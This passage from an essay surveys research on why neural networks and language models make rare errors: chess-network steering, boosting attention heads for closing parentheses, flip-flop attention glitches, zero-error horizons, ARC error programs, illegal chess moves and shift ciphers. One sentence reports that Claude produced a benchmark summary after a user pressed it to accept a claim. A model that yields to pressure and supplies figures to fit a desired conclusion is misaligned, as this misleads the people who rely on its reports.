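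A layer's preference for a term, such as king safety, is the sum of the changes each move would make to that term, weighted by the probability the layer gives each move. If a layer gives a probability of 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 0.3 to one that reduces it by 20, its preference for king safety is 7 − 6 = 1. The early and middle layers favoured attacking terms. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the king and limiting the opponent's threats.

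The researchers then tried to reverse this shift. For each preference, they found the direction in the network's activity that most increased it, averaged over positions from ordinary games, and pushed the activity along or against that direction. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer worked best. The push was fairly large, at half the length of the average activity vector.

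With this change, the network solved 92.4 per cent of the general puzzles, up from 88.6 per cent. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, but this figure should be read with caution because the network had failed all of them before and could only improve. On the general puzzles, where it could also get worse, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and lost 129 that it had previously solved.

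Leela's errors on the forgotten puzzles are poor predictions of its training target, unlike the Lichess network's early endings. Leela is trained to predict which moves a search will examine most, not to solve puzzles, so the search itself might have favoured the quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, and on average 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. The most likely explanation for the errors is that cautious moves are usually good in ordinary games, and the network also prefers them in unusual positions where they aren't.

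Given enough time, the complete program's search often corrects the error by finding the winning move in forgotten puzzles, although the last layer delays this.

### Closing parentheses

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found a similar conflict in language models that write code. They tested seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters on unfinished lines such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it has to choose the right one. Errors with parentheses are not limited to small or old models, as GPT-5.2 also makes them.

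All seven models were nearly perfect when the line needed one or two. They differed widely on longer ones:

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Only a few of these error rates are low, and several models fail every time. A model that always fails on four parentheses has something closer to a bug than a slip, in the terms used for human errors.

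A transformer's final scores are approximately a sum of contributions from its attention heads and neurons. Rai and colleagues checked which of the four tokens each contribution scored highest. A component that always scored the four-parenthesis token highest would be right on every line that needed four parentheses without counting, so they classed a component as sound only if it was at least 70 per cent accurate on two or more of the four kinds of line.

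In CodeLlama, only 27 of 1,024 heads were accurate on one kind of line, six on two kinds, and one on all four. That head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96 per cent. It mainly took its information from the name of the first function on the line. Most other components raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one, so the model's answer depended on the combined effect of many unreliable components.

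To change that balance, the researchers ranked the heads by how many kinds of line they handled and then by how reliably they favoured the right token. They multiplied the output of the top heads by a number between 1.1 and 2, using the same heads and number for every line. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent on lines that needed three or four parentheses. With up to 60 heads boosted, every model reached about 100 per cent on every kind of line, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Boosting neurons helped much less.

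In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100 per cent. Yavuz had found the same kind of redundancy among neurons in two-step questions.

### Whether the intervention supplied the answer

Both studies changed a network and obtained right answers that it had not given before. One possible reason is that the network already had the answer and the change removed an obstacle. Another is that the change supplied something the network lacked. Each study ran some checks that help to separate these:

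| Concern | Chess steering | Boosting heads for parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance might help | 50 random directions helped much less | No test with random heads, but heads chosen by another method often failed to help the smaller models |
| The setting might fit only the test items | Strength chosen on half of the puzzles and tested on the other half | Heads and multiplier chosen on separate lines, which differed from the test lines only in the number |
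| Other answers might get worse | 129 solved puzzles lost | Lines with one or two parentheses unaffected; scores on a general coding test changed by −0.6 to +5.5 points |
| The change might create answers from nothing | 34.4% of puzzles that no layer had solved also became solvable | GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction |

The solutions to the chess puzzles must have come from the network rather than from the intervention. Sandmann and colleagues chose from about 700 settings (four preferences, 15 layers and 12 strengths) and then added the same vector in every position. That choice could not have supplied the winning moves for thousands of different puzzles.

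The vector could still have worked by making the network favor aggressive moves. Steering did make its play more aggressive, and most of the winning moves were checks or captures. If a position offers only three checks and one of them wins, a network with no look-ahead that picked a check at random would find it a third of the time. The published figures imply that no layer had solved about 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss. In those puzzles, steering did more than restore an answer that an earlier layer had ranked first, although the network may have computed part of the solution without ranking it first.

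An experimenter could combine two of the tests by using steering to recover a solution, then cutting the link that carries information about the player's second move. If the network then lost the solution, the recovered answer must have depended on look-ahead. If it kept playing the right move, a general tendency to play checks and captures would be a better explanation.

For parentheses, the intervention would have needed to supply much less information. All test lines of one kind share the same correct answer, so the four kinds have only four answers in total, and the labelled examples that Rai and colleagues used to rank the heads contained everything needed for the test. However, the researchers could only amplify existing contributions, which limits the concern that the intervention itself supplied the answers. For one fixed setting to work on all four kinds of line, the amplified activity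 must already have varied with the number of open parentheses. The failure on arithmetic also shows that boosting heads doesn't automatically produce right answers.

I expect a test on differently written code to be more informative than another set of numbers, because the best head in CodeLlama relied heavily on a function name. A head that tracks open parentheses should also work with other functions, brackets inside lists, and comments between the brackets.

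The case for a working mechanism is stronger in some models than in others. CodeLlama closed four parentheses correctly 87 per cent of the time, and one of its heads did better alone, so its errors seem to occur when unreliable mechanisms outweigh a sound one. GPT-2 XL never closed four correctly. It had useful parts, but they were not properly balanced, and no single head was accurate on all four kinds of line. Whether it lacked part of the procedure or had the procedure but was prevented from using it depends on how one defines competence.

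### A memory of one bit

Some networks make rare errors because the mechanism itself is slightly wrong, rather than because something else outweighs it. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, studied this with a task that requires remembering a single 0 or 1. A sequence consists of three instructions, each followed by a bit:

- *Write* stores the bit that follows it.
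- *Ignore* comes with a random bit that has no effect.
- *Read* must be followed by the bit that came with the most recent write.

For example, "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read 0" is valid, but "write 0, ignore 1, write 1, read 0" is invalid because the last write stored a 1. Only one value is correct after a read, so any other output is an impossible error.

Carrying in addition uses the same kind of memory. A column that totals 9 acts as an ignore, and any other column acts as a write. Adder B's memory fails after two ignores.

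Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 256 instructions, about 80 per cent of which were ignores. Nearly all the networks made no errors on 1,000 new sequences of the same kind, which contained 26,508 reads. For each network that made no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate on ordinary sequences below about 1 in 9,000.

The researchers then tested the transformers on sequences that were rare in training. In one test set, about 98 per cent of the instructions were ignores, which created long gaps between writes and reads. The probability of a run of 50 ignores before a given read is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, at the training frequency, and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, at the test frequency. A second test set had only about 10 per cent ignores, so reads and writes came close together. The transformers made scattered errors on both sets, and networks that differed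 only in their random starting weights and training examples had very different error rates.

These networks had learned something close to the right method, rather than using only the last few tokens. A network that used only the last few tokens would have to guess after a long gap, but the transformers were mostly right even there. It would also have no trouble with the crowded sequences, where the transformers still made errors. The faults in their method were therefore not confined to one easily described kind of input.

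Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do the task perfectly. They suggested two reasons why trained networks still make mistakes.

One is that attention can become too diluted. An attention head gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If its scores can only range from −σ to σ, the largest weight it can give to one of *T* tokens is

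e^σ / (e^σ + (*T* − 1)e^−σ)

With σ = 3, the head puts 96 per cent of its attention weight on the correct token when there are 16 tokens, but 44 per cent when there are 512. The rest goes to tokens it should ignore. If later steps cancel the contribution of those tokens exactly, the answer is unaffected, but a small remainder could change it when two candidate answers score almost equally.

The other concerns position. The head has to find the most recent write, so its scores must depend on both a token's identity and its position. In a simplified one-layer network, Liu and colleagues showed that one term in the score grows with the product of two positions. Unless the weights make that term exactly zero, it directs attention to the wrong token in a long enough sequence. A value close to zero may cause no errors at the lengths and gaps common in training, so training does little to correct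 it.

The experiments support the idea that networks make these errors because they see too few rare sequences in training. When Liu and colleagues added sequences with very many or very few ignores to the training data, errors became much rarer, and tests detected none in 6 of 25 networks. Training penalties that forced attention onto fewer tokens reduced errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them, partly because a head could then concentrate its attention on the wrong write. Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers in all.

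For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates an internal memory. It made no errors in any of 100 training runs, with a twentieth of the training examples. The original data was therefore enough to learn the task, and the errors reflect how transformers learned it. Liu and colleagues proposed that similar faults cause some reasoning errors in large language models, but did not test this inside such a model.

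The transformers' errors would look like slips to an outside observer because they are rare and have no obvious pattern. A search inside the networks might not find a correct answer that something else outweighed, because the memory itself may have returned the wrong bit on the sequences where the errors occurred.

### Mistakes already present in the internal state

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found errors of this second kind in small language models they trained from scratch on artificial school mathematics word problems. The quantities in a problem, such as the number of backpacks in a classroom, depend on one another. A solution calculates the necessary quantities one at a time. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the calculations simple, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing the steps.

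The researchers used probes to read whether a quantity was necessary for the answer and whether the model could calculate it next. As in the Othello work, they also trained probes on a network with random weights, and those probes were much less accurate.

Some mistakes were visible before the model wrote anything. When Ye and colleagues replaced the original question with a new one about the same problem, the model sometimes reached the right answer but calculated quantities it did not need. It calculated 1,566 such quantities on the longest problems in one set of tests. Before the first step of the solution, the probe had classed only 23.6 per cent of them as unnecessary, although its accuracy on all quantities was 92.0 per cent. The model's plan therefore already contained the unnecessary step in about three-quarters of cases.

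For wrong answers, the researchers read the model's state just before the first faulty step. On the longest problems, a probe for whether a quantity was both necessary and ready to calculate was 98.3 per cent accurate overall, but only 47.2 per cent accurate on 671 quantities that began an error. In slightly more than half of these cases, the internal state wrongly marked the quantity as a suitable next step, and the model then calculated it.

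Ye and colleagues emphasise those cases, but the others are just as relevant. In nearly half of the errors, the probe correctly indicated that the quantity was not a suitable next step, but the model calculated it anyway. These errors may resemble Leela's forgotten puzzles, where the right information was present but something else determined the output, or the probe may have picked up information that the model did not use. The researchers compared the probes' readings with the errors but did not change the model's internal state, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

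## Errors of large language models, studied from outside

Ye and colleagues could read a model's internal state just before a mistake because they had trained the model themselves. People outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can only send questions to those companies' leading models and read the answers, which puts them in much the same position as the linguists who collected slips of the tongue. Unlike the linguists, they can ask as many questions as they can afford, choose every input, repeat it and change one feature at a time.

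### The smallest question a model gets wrong

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, searched for errors by starting with the easiest questions and working upwards. The result is a measure called the zero-error horizon, the largest size at which a model answers every question of that size or smaller correctly. It holds for one model and one prompt under greedy decoding. The size of a multiplication is the larger of its two numbers, and the size of a string is its length. These are the horizons of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with an error it made at the next size up:

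| Task | Horizon | Question it got wrong | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Are the parentheses balanced? | 10 | A string of 11 parentheses | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours that keep linked points different | 4 | Five points with four links | 2 | 3 |

The multiplication prompt asked for only the integer, so the model could not write out any working, and it had no calculator or other tool. These limits explain some of the weakness, but not all of it. In January 2026 Sato also tried the parentheses string in OpenAI's web interface, where the model could reason at length before answering. It still often called the string balanced, though its answers varied between attempts.

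The horizons are based on very different amounts of evidence. A horizon of 126 means 15,876 correct products, while a horizon of 4 for odd and even means only 30 correct strings, few enough to memorize individually. The parentheses horizon covers 2,046 strings, but only 64 of them are balanced, so a model that always answered "no" would have got 97 per cent right. The error on the string of 11 is more informative than most of those successes, because a string with an odd number of parentheses can't be balanced, and no correct method of counting or pairing them could give the answer "balanced".

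The wrong product looks more like the result of a procedure. Long multiplication splits 127 × 82 into 127 × 80 = 10,160 and 127 × 2 = 254. Adding these requires a carry from the tens column, where 6 + 5 = 11, and dropping that carry gives 10,314. But a model could also be wrong by exactly 100 if it worked out the last digits separately from the rough size of the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

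Models newer than GPT-5.2 may well answer all four questions correctly, but that alone would not show that their horizons are higher. Sato points out that if a model has a horizon of 100 and a slight variant of it makes one mistake at size 10, the variant's horizon is 9, so each new model needs a complete search.

### Whether larger models learn to multiply

Sato also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The models range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Sato argues that the small models mostly remember products and that the large ones have moved towards an arithmetic procedure. The evidence includes a correlation between whether a model got a product right and how often that product appears in C4, a large collection of web text. It also includes the share of errors that differ from the right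 answer by a multiple of 10 up to 100, and so keep the last digit correct.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Horizon | Errors off by a multiple of 10, up to 100 | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0 | 58% | 0.27 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 | 78% | 0.20 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 | 86% | 0.04 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 | 90% | 0.04 |

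The correlation falls from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest partly because errors become rarer, and a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't get near 1 when one of the outcomes is rare. If a share *p* of the answers is wrong and few products are equally common, the highest possible correlation is about √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), even when every error falls on the least common products. This maximum is 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.21 for the largest. As a share of its maximum, the correlation falls more gently, from 31 per cent to 18 per cent.

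Frequency is also confounded with difficulty. Products of small numbers are common in text and easy to compute by any method, so a model that multiplied properly but sometimes made mistakes in long calculations would also show some correlation between frequency and accuracy.

The last digits are weak evidence for a different reason. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it as a table of 100 entries. If it combined that table with a rough estimate of the answer's size, most of its wrong answers would be off by a multiple of 10. This is already true of 58 per cent of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which Sato regards as relying on memory. The figure would be about 10 per cent if wrong answers ended in random digits. Part of the later rise could come from larger models making closer estimates, because an answer that is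 wrong by 200 doesn't count.

Sato's main example is the 32-billion-parameter model's answer to 34 × 29, which was 1,006 instead of 986. Sato says a carrying mistake in long multiplication might cause this kind of error. However, dropping a carry would make the answer too low, by 30 or 200 depending on which carry is dropped and which number is on top. An answer that is 20 too high would require a stranger mistake, such as carrying 5 instead of 3. The exact size of an error is a better test of whether a model uses long multiplication than its last digit, because long multiplication makes only a few errors likely for each product and estimation does not.

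Some of the small models' errors are much easier to interpret. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got every product up to 20 × 20 right but gave 42 for 1 × 21. Multiplying by 1 is trivial in any step-by-step method, so a model using such a method should not get 1 × 21 wrong when it gets 19 × 18 right. This is good evidence that the model was not multiplying step by step, at least on that question.

Sato's strongest argument is that the errors don't occur among small numbers. A memory with random gaps would have some there, and the horizon would stay low. The 72-billion model got 141 of the 9,801 products wrong, but none of the 1,764 products up to 42 × 42. If the errors had been scattered at random, the chance of this would have been less than one in 100 billion. That rules out random gaps, but a model with an imperfect memory would also have more gaps among large numbers, because those products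 are rarer in text.

The same difficulty affects Sato's finding that carries hurt large models relatively more than small ones. Questions without carries use small digits, so they also tend to have smaller and more familiar answers. Together, the results make it unlikely that the largest models simply look up memorised products, but they do not distinguish long multiplication from the mixture of narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found inside Llama3-8B.

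### Fitting programs to wrong answers

Brown and Burton explained pupils' subtraction errors by changing steps in a correct procedure until it produced the pupils' answers. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) automated this approach for a much more open-ended task. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The solver sees usually two to five examples and has to apply the rule to a new grid. One rule colours the least common shape red and all the others blue.

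For each wrong answer, the method works as follows:

1. Take a program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a small language for manipulating grids.
2. Give a language model the puzzle, the program and the wrong answer, and ask for changes to a few lines that would produce that answer. Collect 15 proposals.
3. Run each changed program and keep it if its output matches the wrong answer. On grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ.

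The language model only proposes a possible fault, and running the program tests that proposal. In the puzzle with the red shape, a common human error matched the output of a program that coloured the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

LeGris and colleagues applied this method to 6,261 different wrong answers from people and 4,166 from two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, making four model settings in all. The programs reproduced 49 per cent of the human errors and between 51 and 63 per cent of the errors in each model setting. On some puzzles, they also tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all, and this reproduced only about a quarter of the human errors on those puzzles.

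The fitted programs were shorter than the correct ones, which suggests that people and models often settle for a simpler rule. But the method favours short programs, because it replaces lines without adding any and then deletes code that no longer has an effect. As a control, the researchers asked for changed programs that still gave the right answer. On the puzzles with solutions written by people, these were 5.2 per cent shorter than the originals, while the programs for human errors were 19.1 per cent shorter. Most of the shortening therefore came from the errors. However, the control can't correct for errors that the method misses, which will tend to be those where somebody made the rule more complicated.

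A median of two programs reproduced each error a person made, so an error often does not identify one faulty rule. The researchers measured this problem by planting 148 known faults in correct programs. With up to three changes allowed, the method found at least one program that reproduced the error in 99.3 per cent of cases, but it recovered the planted fault in only about two-thirds of cases or slightly fewer. The planted faults were also simpler than many real ones, since 124 of them changed just one line.

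There is another reason to doubt that people held the rules that the programs express. Only 22.6 per cent of the reproduced human errors had programs that gave the right output for at least one of the examples. The rest had programs that got every example wrong, and it is hard to see why anyone would infer such a rule from those examples. Some of these people may have found the right rule but applied it incorrectly. For Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate machine setting, nearly half of the reproduced errors had programs that fitted at least one example.

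The study gives little evidence of how common slips are, because LeGris and colleagues removed most of the likely ones beforehand. They left out answers on larger grids that had only one or two wrong cells, which they attributed mainly to misplaced clicks, as well as blank grids and copies of grids from the puzzle. The programs therefore reproduce half of the errors that already looked like wrong rules, rather than half of all errors.

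### Illegal moves by commercial models

In chess, the rules that an answer should follow are already known. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had every pair of 11 models from early 2026 play 40 games. On each turn, the model received the current position in a standard notation and all earlier moves, but no list of legal moves. If it gave an invalid move, it received only a notice that the move was invalid, and it had up to three more attempts before it lost the game.

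| Model | Failed attempts per game |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Fewer than 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Usually well below 1 |
| o3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Up to about 1.7, depending on the opponent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | More than 5, often more than 10 |

These figures include moves written in the wrong format, so they are upper limits on illegal moves. If a player makes about 40 moves in a game, the two Gemini models failed on fewer than one move in 200. The Spectator had remarked of the exhibition that launched the arena that most games ended in checkmate instead of disqualification.

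The models received the position on every turn, so they did not have to reconstruct it from the moves. Losing track of a long game is therefore a poor explanation for these errors, though a model could still misread the notation, which writes three empty squares in a row as a 3.

Nevertheless, in games with many failed attempts, only about 10 to 20 per cent of those attempts came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised standard openings and that later positions are more complex. Weak models are also usually losing by then, so their kings are more often in check. A check leaves very few legal moves, so a habit that produces legal moves in quiet positions will often produce an illegal one there. Two findings fit this explanation. Moves that left the king in check were a frequent error, and models failed more often against stronger opponents.

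The researchers also started games from 20 popular openings and found the same pattern. This is a weak test of memorisation because popular openings are familiar too. The random openings that Balogh and Jelasity used would better distinguish between the explanations.

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of letting a model get a list of legal moves. The models played 30 games in each condition against an opponent that moved at random. A score of 100 means winning every game, and 50 means as many wins as losses.

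| Information available | Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | o4-mini (low effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Position in standard notation, legal moves on request | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Position in standard notation, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Grok 3 Mini did much worse without the list. The difference for o4-mini is two or three games out of 30, which could easily be chance. According to the paper's main text, o4-mini improved without the list, but that comparison also changes how the board is presented to the model. Scores measure legality only indirectly, because a list of legal moves may also help a model find better moves.

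Models sometimes chose a move that was not on the list of legal moves they had just received. Losing track of the board or not knowing a rule cannot explain this, because the model only had to copy a move from the list. A habit may have outweighed the list, or the model may not have used the list at all. Many failures had nothing to do with chess. Across 76 models, 62 per cent of the recorded mistakes were replies that the program could not interpret as an action, and the other 38 per cent were illegal moves.

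These distinctions matter for a popular argument that illegal chess moves prove language models have no adequate record of the board. jonathan (2026) makes this argument in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, relying on a summary of ChessBench, a website that ranks language models. According to the summary, giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent. Claude wrote the summary after jonathan had pressed it to accept the claim, and it doesn't specify the version of Claude Opus or the number of positions. The figures are not reliable without the benchmark's own records. Even if they are right, they don't support the conclusion. A list of legal moves removes the need to know the rules as well as the position, so we can't tell from the improvement which of the two was missing. The 27 per cent of moves that were still illegal must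 have had some other cause.

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, propose a more direct test of whether a model has lost track of the board, which doesn't need access to the model's internal activity. They compare the legal moves in the position a model predicts with those in the true position, so a misplaced piece counts only as far as it changes which moves are legal. They found that models track the board less well over long sequences. A tester could go further and check whether an illegal move would have been legal in the position the model reported. But as with Claude's description of how it adds, the board a model reports may not be the one it used to choose its move.

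### Three patterns in one cipher

Studies of shift ciphers offer a clearer way to separate imitation from faulty execution. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, which is decoded by counting back three places from each letter. The steps are the same for every message. A shift of 13 is by far the most common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and punchlines.

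In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which each letter had been shifted 13 places through the alphabet. It got 51 per cent right when the original sentence was probable and 13 per cent right when it was an improbable sequence of words. A system that only counted back through the alphabet would have done equally well on both.

Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and McCoy followed this up in 2024 with all 25 shifts and seven-letter words. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, its accuracy was zero on most shifts. When it worked letter by letter in writing, its accuracy averaged 32 per cent. They then used the pattern of errors to work out what the model was doing in its written steps. For illustration, if a model counts backwards one place at a time and has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step, its accuracy on a seven-letter word with shift *s* is 0.99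 to the power 7*s*. If it instead counts forwards whenever that is shorter, a shift of 25 takes only one step per letter.

| Method | Shift 1 | Shift 12 | Shift 13 | Shift 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts back, with slips | 93% | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| Counts in the shorter direction, with slips | 93% | 43% | 40% | 93% |
| Remembers only the most common cipher | Near 0 | Near 0 | High | Near 0 |

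In a shift cipher, a shift of 13 helps distinguish two ways of decoding, because it is the hardest shift for a model that counts in the shorter direction and the easiest for one that relies on memory. GPT-4 showed both patterns, as its accuracy fell with larger shifts and recovered towards 25, but also had a peak at 13. Accuracy also rose from 26 to 70 per cent as the hidden word became more probable. When GPT-4's final answer did not match the letters it had just written out, the answer tended to be a more likely word.

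Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the model was combining memorisation with a noisy form of real reasoning. GPT-4 was almost perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, which supports the claim about reasoning. It could evidently carry out the shifting procedure, and most of its errors with letters came from something other than the shifting.

OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did far better on rare shifts. But McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that the probability of the message still mattered. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. Longer reasoning had nearly removed the advantage of the common cipher but only weakened the effect of message probability, the other sign of imitation.

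### Tests that separate slips from bugs

The cipher studies used thousands of specially designed questions. Someone who has found a single strange error in a commercial model can start with simpler tests.

| Test | If it was a slip | If it is a bug | If the model imitates surface patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Error rarely returns | Model usually fails again, perhaps with another wrong answer | Model usually fails again |
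| Take a majority vote | Right answer wins | Wrong answer may win | Wrong answer may win |
| Reword the question | Error rarely returns | Failure continues | Failure may come and go with the wording |
| Supply the hidden state | Makes little difference | Failure stops if the fault lay in working out the state | Failure may continue |
| Match questions for frequency | Slips depend on the number of steps | Failures follow the faulty step | Rare versions fail more often |

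Repeating a question helps to explain an error only when the model samples its answers. Suppose a model fails once and the tester asks the same question 20 more times. If the model errs at random on 1 per cent of tries, the chance of two or more further failures is 1.7 per cent. Several failures would therefore suggest that something about the question causes them.

A model that keeps failing the same puzzle may give different wrong answers. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B had ten tries at each grid puzzle, and the 5,456 errors that LeGris and colleagues kept included 4,166 different grids, counting each setting separately. At least two-thirds of those grids must have appeared only once. GPT-OSS-120B at low effort solved only 25 per cent of its attempts, so it must often have failed the same puzzle repeatedly with different answers, which suggests more than random slips. Pupils who were missing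 a step in subtraction also gave varying wrong answers when they improvised different repairs.

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers can correct a model's occasional errors. If a model errs independently on 5 per cent of tries, a majority of five answers will be wrong only about once in 860 questions. But if it fails on 60 per cent of tries at a particular question, always with the same wrong answer, a vote of five will be wrong 68 per cent of the time. OpenAI's results for o1 on a mathematics competition, which Kolasani and colleagues quote, suggest that models have both kinds of failure. A single answer was right 74 per cent of the time, and the most common of 64 answers was right 83 per cent of the time. Using a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 answers raised this to 93 per cent. So on some questions o1 could produce the right answer, but it was not the model's most common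 answer.

Rewording a problem tests whether an error comes from the problem itself or from one way of phrasing it. Sato asked the Qwen2.5 models for the same products with five prompts. The 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43, while the 7-billion-parameter model's stayed at 21 or 22. An error that disappears after rewording may have been a slip, or the model may be following surface patterns. Testers can distinguish these by repeating each wording several times. Slips should be about equally common under every wording, while surface patterns should consistently cause more errors under some wordings than others.

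Chess allows a stricter version of this test, because a tester can change every square without changing who is winning. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, rotated positions without pawns, the only pieces whose moves depend on the board's orientation. They asked models to evaluate each position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. GPT-5.1's average error was about 362 centipawns on standard positions and more than 2,500 in the rotation test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo were much more consistent. Some of GPT-5.1's larger error may be due to the extreme evaluations that endgames without pawns can have. Still, a model that judged positions from the relations between the pieces should give nearly the same value after a rotation.

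Supplying the hidden state works best in stages. In chess, a tester can first provide the moves, then the position, then the list of legal moves. If the illegal moves stop once the model is given the position, it had probably lost track of the board. If they stop only once it is given the list, the model has the rules wrong or misapplies them. If they still continue, neither losing track of the board nor mistakes with the rules can be the cause. For GPT-5.2's error on 11000, a tester could similarly ask how many 1s the string contains and then, separately, whether that number is odd. Rai and colleagues found both sound and unreliable components for closing parentheses inside smaller models. Giving a larger model a running count of the open parentheses might therefore show whether it fails at counting or at using the count.

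Testing whether frequency affects errors requires questions that take about the same work but differ in how often they appear in text. Cipher shifts of 12 and 13 are a good pair because a shift of 13 is far more common but takes only one more step per letter. For multiplication, a tester could compare 24 × 7, which often appears in descriptions of round-the-clock services, with 7 × 24. Both orders use the same digit products and have the same answer. One such pair is weak evidence, but if a model failed more often on the rarer order across hundreds of pairs, the difficulty of the arithmetic could not easily explain the difference.

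## Whether a rare failure counts against competence

People who agree that a model has made an impossible error can still disagree about what it shows. Sceptics take it as proof that the model never learned the rule, while their opponents reply that a system can have learned a rule and still fail to use it.

### The sceptic's argument

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described asking ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight. It correctly answered that only knights can jump. But in a game a reader had sent him, ChatGPT had moved its queen over a knight. "No experienced human chess player would ever try to do that," Marcus wrote. In another game, OpenAI's o3 tried to capture a knight with a pinned pawn. The capture would have given check but exposed o3's own king.

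The argument behind such examples has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that has the rule could not make this error.
2. The model made this error.
3. Therefore, the model does not have the rule.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes the second premise, but the first is too strong. At the 2017 World Blitz Championship, the grandmaster Ernesto Inarkiev answered Magnus Carlsen's check by giving check himself, leaving his own king under attack. His mistake was much like o3's, and nobody concluded that he didn't know the rule.

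More plausibly, a system with the rule would make this error very rarely. The error is then evidence that the system lacks the rule, though not proof, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. The queen's jump is better evidence than the pinned pawn, because strong players overlook pins far more often than they move a queen through another piece. Frequent errors also strengthen the case. Marcus quotes the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who forced o3 into illegal moves after four and six moves, which is hard to reconcile with a firm grasp of the rules. The argument is much weaker for Gemini 3 Pro, which rarely failed in the Game Arena tests.

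Marcus blames the errors on the lack of a world model, by which he means a stable internal record that the system updates as things change. He thinks language models get through the opening by repeating familiar moves and get lost once positions become unfamiliar. The early illegal moves in Acher's games fit this explanation only if he had steered the games away from familiar openings. Marcus also mentions Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that language models can encode simple facts faithfully but fail to decode them faithfully. He suspects the truth is worse. But if models handle chess positions the way these researchers describe, a model could record the board correctly and still play an illegal move.

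### Correct definitions and failed uses

A person who can explain why a queen can't jump a knight can normally apply the rule. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we can't assume the same of language models. They say exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to detect the mistake.

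"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that a person can get all right only if their interpretation is *f*\*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets a whole keystone set right but its *f* still differs from *f*\* somewhere. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme.

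Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to classify examples, generate their own and edit existing ones.

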